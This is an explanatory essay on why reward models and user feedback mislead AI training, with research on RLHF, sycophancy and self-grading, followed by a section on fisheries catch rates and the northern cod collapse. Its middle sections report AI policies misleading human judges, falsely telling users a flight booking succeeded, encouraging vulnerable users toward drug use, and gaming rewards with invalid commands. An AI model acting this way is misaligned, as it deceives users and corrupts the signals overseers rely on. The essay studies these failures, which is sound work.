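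Using answers from other models may add less variety than developers expect. Across the 105 models in Parikh's study, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of answers. One-word answers are an extreme case, but they suggest that pairs drawn from several models can have the same gaps as pairs drawn from one.

### Labels that go missing

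Developers and users rarely label a random sample of pairs. If the choice of pairs depends only on the prompts and answers, it affects how much a reward model can learn from the data, but it doesn't change the probability that the label for a given pair favours one answer over the other. If the choice also depends on the verdict, the labels are biased, and even a perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data would learn the wrong preferences.

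Developers who filter by reward score usually do so before judges label the pairs. In the "maximum difference" strategy, which Shen and colleagues included in their tests, developers send judges the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. If the reward model wrongly gives an excellent answer a middling score, that answer may never reach a judge, and the error persists. Discarding labels that contradict the reward model as presumed noise would be worse, because it removes the evidence that could correct the model.

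Whether users rate an answer often depends on what they thought of it. Suppose 1,000 users see an answer of type A, which satisfies 70% of them, and another 1,000 see one of type B, which satisfies 50%. For both types, one in ten satisfied users clicks thumbs-up. One in ten dissatisfied users of type A clicks thumbs-down, but type B fails so badly that most of its dissatisfied users close the app, and only one in fifty clicks thumbs-down.

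| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 500 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 50 |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 10 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 70% | 83% |

A reward model trained on these ratings would score type B higher. With 100 times as many users, the percentages would be the same. In general,

log-odds of a positive rating = true log-odds of satisfaction + log(rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

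The second term is log 5, or about 1.6, for type B and zero for type A. Developers could subtract it if they knew how often dissatisfied users stay silent, but they can't learn that from the ratings alone. Counting every missing thumbs-up as a negative, as in the user-feedback method that relied on "love" reactions, would rank the types correctly here, at 7% against 5%, but only because satisfied users of both types are equally likely to click.

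Users who leave for good also change whose preferences the data represent. If a policy writes long answers and people who want short ones stop using the product, later ratings will come mostly from people who like long answers. Each rating may be sincere, but the developers will overestimate how popular long answers are.

### Which trait earned the preference?

Even a complete and honest set of labels can leave the reason for a preference unclear. Suppose every pair contains an accurate list and an inaccurate paragraph. Judges care only about accuracy, so the true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for lists. Both features always differ by the same amount, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would fit equally well, and so would 0 for accuracy and 1 for lists, which would make the reward model score an inaccurate list above an accurate paragraph.

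This problem is called *confounding*. It is rarely total, since some accurate answers are not lists. If the two feature differences have a correlation of ρ, developers need roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels to estimate each weight as precisely as they could with uncorrelated features. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that RLHF can amplify an unwanted trait that accompanies quality, because labels record which answer is better but not why.

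Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. A reward model has to predict what a judge would have chosen if an answer had been different in one respect. It can learn this from observed labels under certain conditions. One is *overlap*, meaning that the data include all the relevant combinations of traits, such as accurate answers with and without lists. Another is that nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a person sees and which ones they prefer.

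To test how much overlap matters, the researchers used answers rated separately for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They tested each reward model on new answers with the same correlation as its training data and on answers where the correlation was negative.

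| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose, accuracy on familiar data fell by less than 2 points, while accuracy on the changed data fell by almost 7. An ordinary test on held-out pairs would therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two traits is 0.63, so the third row is close to real conditions. Policy training can break such a correlation if one trait is easier to produce than the other.

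The second condition often fails when people rate answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could learn that technical answers suit specialised questions, whoever asks them. In an experiment with real prompts and partly synthetic labels, one group of judges valued helpfulness and the other valued harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three different reward models all scored below 55% at predicting a group's preferences on the other kind of prompt. Mixing the prompts between groups improved all three. The reward models received each judge's objective as an input, but developers usually don't know that objective.

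Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models rely on five superficial traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The language model then rewrote the result without the trait, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and four reward models scored them.

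On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. The average correlation between having more of a trait and winning was −0.12 for human judgements and +0.36 for the reward models, so people slightly disliked these traits overall, while the reward models favoured them.

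Confounding in the training data is a likely cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset behind all four reward models, when only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon in controlled pairs, its correlation with human preference was lower than in the training data, which is consistent with jargon having been credited for qualities that came with it. The evidence is indirect because the study did not train reward models from the start on data without these imbalances.

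As a policy's answers become less varied, errors in the reward model can become very hard to detect, even with judges the policy hasn't persuaded. Suppose a reward model gives lists too much credit. Policy training then makes lists more common, until almost every answer is one. In a new pair, both answers get the same undeserved credit, so it cancels out of the predicted preference. The reward model can predict the judges' labels perfectly, and retraining on them gives it no signal to change the weight on lists. Developers would discover the error only from pairs that differ in format, such as controlled pairs or the few that the policy still writes.

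## What happens when the policy sways its judges or grades itself?

New labels can correct a reward model only if the judges are right more often than they are wrong. A policy that has learned to make its answers look correct can lower the judges' accuracy, and a model that grades its own answers may overlook the same errors when grading as when writing.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known correct answers, so that each human verdict could be checked. In the reading task, a policy based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test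 for the problem (34 on average).

The team trained the reading policy against two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

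The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had the story and three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They judged answers from the policies before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which policy wrote each answer, and earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose with all three rewards, but correctness barely improved with any.

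| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so it compares like with like.

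In the first row, the judges ended up right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. If every verdict had that same chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent judges would be right only 34% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Collecting several labels per answer, the usual remedy for noisy labels, would therefore make the final labels less accurate.

The judges were still careful. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on each answer from the trained policy (558 seconds, against 540 for the starting policy) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On the reading task, both policies made up evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted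 themselves less often.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The programming judges became more confident and better calibrated. The reading judges often chose "unsure", because nothing in the training had rewarded convincing arguments. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

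### Was the experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems that Wen and colleagues had not described. The training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it, which gave the policy little incentive to be correct.

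Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They also tested the new model and prompts with the old defects restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the choice of model or prompts.

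Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. This fairly describes some labelling work, but a developer who noticed that the policy could not see the evidence would normally fix that problem.

The rerun did not include human judges. A policy that is right 72% of the time could be very persuasive in the other 28%, and no one has measured how often people would accept those errors. The criticism also applies less to programming, where the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions. Nor does it change the finding that the policy learned to persuade a reward model that could not see the story, and that its arguments then also persuaded people who could. The experiment is good evidence that persuasion can transfer from a reward model to people, but weak evidence about how often standard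 RLHF produces it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds a similar pattern with different measures. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

Preference training may not be the only cause of such behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of human preference in the HH-RLHF dataset. It also notes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before preference training. A reward model might therefore amplify a tendency the policy already had.

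### When the users are the judges

A policy usually has far more information it can use to sway users than to sway paid judges, because users reveal their opinions, moods and wishes in the conversation they later rate. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already made deployed systems misleading, and their doubts concern only training on paid judges' verdicts.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case from a major product. Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while others kept the old version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and chose to launch.

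The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI observed the sycophantic behaviour, the favourable tests and the gap in its evaluations directly, but its explanation is more tentative. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, and that the new reward based on users' clicks had probably amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account includes no comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

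Whatever the cause, the A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had added to the training reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering version earns a higher reward in training and then wins the test too. The testers' unease was vague but valuable because it didn't come from those clicks. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

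### Targeting the users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training under controlled conditions, starting with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the policy talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then trained on those ratings without a separate reward model. The team chose situations in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than an honest one.

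Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the policy tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate honest reports of the error badly, and the policy began telling them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it began encouraging users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to using drugs.

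The team then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward such encouragement. The policy learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. If the policy instead gives it only when some cue appears in the conversation, the change is

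0.02 × P(cue, given a gameable user) − 0.98 × P(cue, given another user)

This is positive if the cue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users. Ratings from the other 98% don't stop the behaviour, because those users almost never encounter it.

The simulation made such cues easy to find. Each conversation began with a description of the user's character, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not call them gullible, but real users rarely provide any description of their character. Language models also played the users and produced the ratings. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on exploitable feedback, but not how much real feedback is exploitable.

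Two safeguards gave limited protection. The first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the therapy policy remained harmful, although it scored better on standard safety tests. The second used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in several settings, but not reliably. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and began to discourage users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

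Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the original training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored the same as the starting policy because the test prompts did not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### Evidence from real users in 2026

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier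 answer higher.

Training a policy on these ratings alone would do little to discourage such conversations. But the finding does not show that the ratings made Claude behave that way, since people who want someone else to decide for them may be both more likely to have such conversations and more likely to be pleased with them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to versions of a model, so they could test cause and effect. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4 mini "objective" (putting accuracy above agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and kept a baseline without such instructions. When a simulated user pressed each version to accept a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with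 one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people used one to improve their emails.

Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the baseline. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the lower ratings did not reflect worse results. Training a policy on ratings like these would push it away from frank disagreement, but perhaps not make it much more agreeable than the baseline. But with about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest preference for flattery.

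User feedback can also improve a product, especially when users can see whether the answer worked. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. The company can release an updated version every five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data science newsletter, the training rewards include these same two reactions. The test therefore shows that training improved the measures it was rewarding, which is weaker evidence than an independent check of the code would be.

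During the same training, the policy also learned to game the reward in two ways. At first, the team discarded any example in which the policy had issued an invalid command to a tool. If success earns one point and failure loses one, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example carries no penalty. The policy began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so the team began counting those examples as failures. Later, the policy began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

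In both cases, the policy influenced which of its failures entered the data, without persuading any user of anything false. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That argument is much weaker for flattery, which tends to leave people satisfied.

### How a model's habits return in its training data

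Swaying can also happen without human judges. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several versions of its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward signal designed to encourage that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

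The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

OpenAI also found many creature words in the data it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. Some of those data came from earlier models, so GPT-5.5 was partly learning to imitate its predecessors' habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions of creatures rose again. The evidence for the biased reward is direct, but the reused data are only a plausible explanation for the later spread, because OpenAI did not report a training run without them. A habit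 of sounding slightly too certain could spread in the same way and be much harder to find than creature words, which are easy to count.

### When self-grading helps

Self-grading can work if a model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. If a policy has a 30% chance of writing a good answer, at least one of four independent attempts will be good 76% of the time. A judge that always recognises a good answer would therefore give the policy a good example to learn from on 76% of prompts, compared with 30% for a judge that picks at random. A real judge falls somewhere between. The gains shrink as the four answers become closer in quality, or as the judge becomes unable to tell them apart.

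In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and about 1,600 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself, and the team used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grading also improved slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with human rankings it had not trained on.

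The rise in agreement with people is the better evidence, because the human rankings did not depend on either model's preferences. The rise in the win rate is harder to interpret, because the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters and AI judges often favour longer answers. The study stopped after these two rounds, so it does not show when the gains would have ended.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues controlled length in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) by preferring shorter answers when scores were close. They also had the model grade its own grading. After four rounds, Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the same test that adjusts for length. Longer answers therefore can't explain all the benefit of self-grading, although the final judge was another language model.

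### Majority votes and their collapse

On tasks with short answers, such as mathematics, a model can grade itself by voting, even when the correct answer is unknown. It answers the same question many times, and training rewards the attempts that match the most common answer.

Suppose the policy's most common answer is correct on 55 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 45, it is right 20% of the time but gives one wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 42%. If training on each question affects only that question, the policy ends up always giving its most common answer. Accuracy rises to 55% overall but falls from 20% to zero on the 45 harder questions. Progress then stops because all attempts at a question agree and receive the same reward.

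Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of training in *TTRL* to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2% without giving it any correct answers. The trained models also beat the starting models' majority votes, which in the example above would mean exceeding 55%, so practice on some questions must have helped with others.

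Such gains may come partly from skills the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Rewarding the majority answer raised accuracy by 27.1 percentage points, almost as much as rewarding the correct answer (29.1 points). But random rewards also raised it by 21.4 points. Because random rewards contain no information about the problems, much of the improvement probably came from bringing out Qwen's existing skills. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in Llama and OLMo models.

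Longer training can undo the benefit. The reward measures only agreement, so a policy can maximize it by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), majority-vote training at first kept pace with training on correct answers, but accuracy later collapsed as the policy began to give the same final answer whatever the question. Agreement was then higher than ever, so the collapse did not show in the reward.

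They found that stopping early could preserve the gains, and used a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop. Labels from a frozen earlier version of the policy also helped. The policy could no longer change the votes it was trained to match, so those votes could not drift towards the same answer to every question, though they could still be wrong.

### Judges that favour their relatives

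Developers can use a different model as the judge, but its errors may still resemble the policy's. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the policy, and that training the two together can entrench them. Suppose a policy gets a fact wrong in 20% of its answers and the judge is also mistaken about 20% of facts. The judge would miss errors in 4% of answers if their mistakes were independent, but in 20% if they were mistaken about the same facts.

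Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied models that judge their own output in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning models to recognise their own text better also increased their preference for it. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, beyond any real difference in quality.

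The bias extends to related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or by a related model. This matters for common training practice, where a developer may use one strong model both to write the example answers and to grade the policy trained on them.

The harm from a judge favouring its own style depends on which answers it compares. In the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus of 0.5 for the judge's style gives an answer in that style a 62% chance of beating an equally good answer in another style. If the policy wrote both answers and they match the judge's style equally well, the bonus cancels out. If one matches it more closely, the label favours that answer, and repeated training moves the policy towards the judge's style. Such a judge could therefore be adequate for spotting a wrong calculation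 in one of two similar answers but misleading for comparing the policy with a competitor.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so a judge may become less independent of the policy as both improve.

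## How can catch rates stay high while fish disappear?

Where independent surveys exist, fisheries scientists can measure how closely catch rates followed a stock as it declined.

### From catch rate to number of fish

A catch rate depends on how many fish there are and on how easily boats catch them:

catch rate = catchability × abundance

*Catchability* is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. If an hour of trawling catches 0.002% of a stock of 100,000 tonnes, the catch rate is 2 tonnes per hour. As long as catchability stays the same, a fall to 1 tonne per hour means half the fish are gone.

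But catchability often rises as a stock shrinks. Scientists usually describe this with a power curve:

catch rate = k × abundance^β

The constant k only sets the scale. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to abundance. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than abundance (*hyperstability*). If β is above 1, it falls faster (*hyperdepletion*), for example because the remaining fish have become warier.

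Suppose β is 0.7. When abundance falls to 10% of its original level, the catch rate falls only to 0.1^0.7, or about 20%. A manager who sees the catch rate halve may conclude that half the stock is left, when the true figure is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 37%.

| β | Catch rate when 10% of the fish are left | Fish left when the catch rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 37% |
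| 0.5 | 32% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3% |

The error carries over into quotas. If the manager believes that 50,000 tonnes remain of an original 100,000 and wants boats to take 20% of them, the quota will be 10,000 tonnes. With β at 0.7, only about 37,000 tonnes remain, so the quota takes 27% of the fish. Limiting effort instead of catch doesn't solve the problem. When abundance has fallen to 10% of its original level, catchability has doubled, so the same number of trawling hours removes twice the share of the stock that it did originally.

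### Why catchability rises

Many fish live in schools or gather to spawn. If a stock loses 90% of its schools but the others stay as dense as before, a net towed through a school still catches as much per hour. Suppose a boat used to need one hour to find a school, and then trawled for six hours at 2 tonnes per hour. With a tenth as many schools, the search takes ten hours, but the catch per hour of trawling is still 2 tonnes. Counting the search as effort would show only part of the decline, because the catch per hour at sea would fall from 1.7 to 0.75 tonnes, which is 44% of its old value, while the number of schools fell to 10%.

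A stock can also shrink into the best part of its range. If nine tenths of the fish disappear and the rest occupy a tenth of the old area, the density there is unchanged. Crews that follow the fish notice no decline in their catch rates, and nobody records the loss elsewhere unless someone keeps sampling the areas the fish have left.

Skilled searching adds to both effects. Skippers remember where they found fish and watch where other boats go, so when schools become ten times as rare, finding one may take much less than ten times as long. New equipment can shorten the search further. A fleet's average skill can also rise without anyone improving, because the less skilled skippers quit. Fisheries scientists call this *effort sorting*. Suppose ten experts catch 4 fish a day each and ten beginners catch 1 each, for an average of 2.5. If the number of fish halves, each expert's catch falls to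 2, and the beginners quit, then the fleet's average is 2, which is still 80% of the old figure.

The time spent handling each fish also limits catch rates when fish are plentiful. Suppose an angler needs 3 minutes to find a fish and 6 minutes to land it and bait the hook again, which allows 6.7 fish per hour. With a tenth as many fish, finding one takes 30 minutes and handling it still takes 6, which allows 1.7 fish per hour, or 25% of the earlier rate.

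Gear can fill up in a similar way, because a hook holds only one fish. If an average of three fish would find each hook on a line, and they arrive independently, about 95% of the hooks catch something. With a tenth as many fish, about 26% do.

The last two mechanisms weaken as fish become scarce. If the fish decline by another 90%, the angler spends almost all the time searching, and the catch rate falls nearly in proportion, to 12% of its previous value. Gathering can keep catch rates high until the last few schools are gone. The power curve is therefore only a summary, and a β estimated at one level of abundance may not hold at another.

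### Testing the curve on 297 series

Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compiled 297 series of catch rates and matched them with abundance estimates from research trawl surveys. On logarithmic scales, the power curve is a straight line whose slope is β:

log(catch rate) = log k + β × log(abundance)

An ordinary regression would give a biased slope, because surveys contain errors too. Random error in the survey spreads out the abundance estimates and makes the line flatter:

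estimated slope = β × (true variance / (true variance + error variance))

If the error variance of log abundance is half the true variance, a catch rate exactly proportional to abundance gives a slope of 0.67 and looks hyperstable.

Harley and colleagues therefore used models that allow for observation error. They also used a random-effects model, which treats the β of each series as a draw from a distribution and estimates its mean and spread. This pools information across many short, noisy series while still allowing β to differ between stocks.

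The mean β for cod, flatfish, and gadiformes (the order that includes cod and its relatives) ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. In simulations, the estimation method overestimated β by about 10%, so the true means may lie between 0.58 and 0.68. The hyperstability is therefore unlikely to be a product of survey error.

The mean is still a poor correction for any particular stock. Cod showed the least hyperstability, with 76% of the estimated distribution of β below 1. If that distribution is normal with a mean of 0.75, its standard deviation is about 0.35. With 10% of the fish left, a cod stock with a β one standard deviation below the mean would have 40% of its old catch rate, and one with a β one standard deviation above the mean would have 8%.

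Catch rates are also noisy. The most precise ones, for flatfish, had a median coefficient of variation of about 0.42, so a typical error was 42% of the value. With β at 0.7, a stock has already fallen to 46% of its original size by the time its underlying catch rate has dropped by 42%.

### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) put the spawning stock at 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 and 22,000 tonnes in 1992, the year Canada closed the fishery.

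*An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 1999) describes how the fishery developed. Until the 1950s, cod in deep water were out of reach. European trawlers then began to fish there, and later did so in winter and early spring too, when the cod were packed together. By the mid-1970s the stock was very small. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, the stock began to recover and a growing Canadian trawler fleet moved in. The total quota almost doubled between 1978 and 1984. In hindsight, scientists had overestimated the stock throughout this period.

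They used a method called *sequential population analysis*, which works backwards from the catch. The five-year-old fish alive at the start of one year are those that boats caught during the year, plus the six-year-olds still alive at the start of the next, plus an allowance for natural deaths. With the usual natural mortality rate of 0.2 per year, the formula is

fish at the start of the year = catch × e^0.1 + survivors × e^0.2

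Scientists can't tell from catch records alone how many fish are alive now, so they need other data to estimate the most recent number of survivors. For northern cod, they used commercial catch rates and research surveys. Suppose boats caught 10 million fish of one age and 20 million survived. The formula gives 35 million at the start of the year. If an inflated index doubles the estimate of survivors to 40 million, the formula gives 60 million, which is 69% too many. Scientists discover the error only gradually, as boats catch fewer fish from that age group than expected.

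The northern cod assessments showed this pattern of repeated downward revisions. Lilly and colleagues list it as one reason for the overestimate, along with changes in how scientists calibrated the analysis and an unusually high research survey result in 1986. Hyperstable catch rates may well have contributed, but they can't explain the whole overestimate, since the 1986 figure came from an independent survey.

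Scientists recognised the error in 1988–1989. Keeping to the target fishing rate would then have required cutting the catch far below recent quotas. Managers suspended the target and reduced quotas more gradually, hoping to spare the industry. Lilly and colleagues cite simulations in which this decision turned a severe decline into a collapse.

Meanwhile, boats could still find dense concentrations of cod. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) sorted research survey tows by the weight of cod they caught.

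| Catch per survey tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100–500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

Suppose tows in the three groups averaged 20, 250 and 1,000 kg in both years. The average over all tows would then have fallen from 85 to 39 kg, but a skipper who went straight to the densest patches would still have averaged 1,000 kg a tow. Hutchings proposed that a small, constant number of dense groups of fish drew in others from the thinner areas around them. After 1992, the share of very dense tows fell to zero.

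Trawlers' records from the same years are consistent with this. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) used data that observers aboard Canadian trawlers collected from 275,488 tows between 1981 and 1992. Catch rates fell steeply in the north of the cod's range in the winter of 1990, but reached a record in the middle that same winter and peaked in the south in 1992.

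Many of the remaining fish were in the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the continental shelf. Rose and colleagues give estimates for the corridor each June, based on acoustic surveys, which measure fish by their echoes.

| Year | Cod in the corridor (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 450,000 |
| 1991 | 300,000 |
| 1992 | 100,000 |
| 1993 | 20,000 |
| 1994 | 2,000 |

The winter fishery's catch rate in the corridor peaked in 1991 and was still high in 1992, so anyone who relied on it would have had no warning of the decline shown in the table. Some of that decline may reflect fish leaving the corridor, because the 1993 surveys found a group of cod farther out, beyond Canadian waters.

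The offshore fishery closed in February 1992, while catch rates in the south were still very high. The estimate of harvestable cod dropped by 500,000 tonnes between 1991 and 1992, and on 2 July Canada stopped cod fishing in its waters, initially for two years. Estimates from research surveys kept falling until 1994 and showed no sign of recovery by 1997.

The offshore surveys could also miss fish near the coast. In 1995, a research vessel unexpectedly found a dense group of cod in Smith Sound, an inlet on the Newfoundland coast. *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), by Canada's fisheries department (DFO), combines trawl surveys with inshore surveys, tagging and landings.

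### Was fishing the only cause?

Hutchings concluded that overfishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. The main alternative theory in the early 1990s was that natural deaths rose suddenly during the very cold winter of 1991, which would explain why surveys found far fewer fish than the catches implied.

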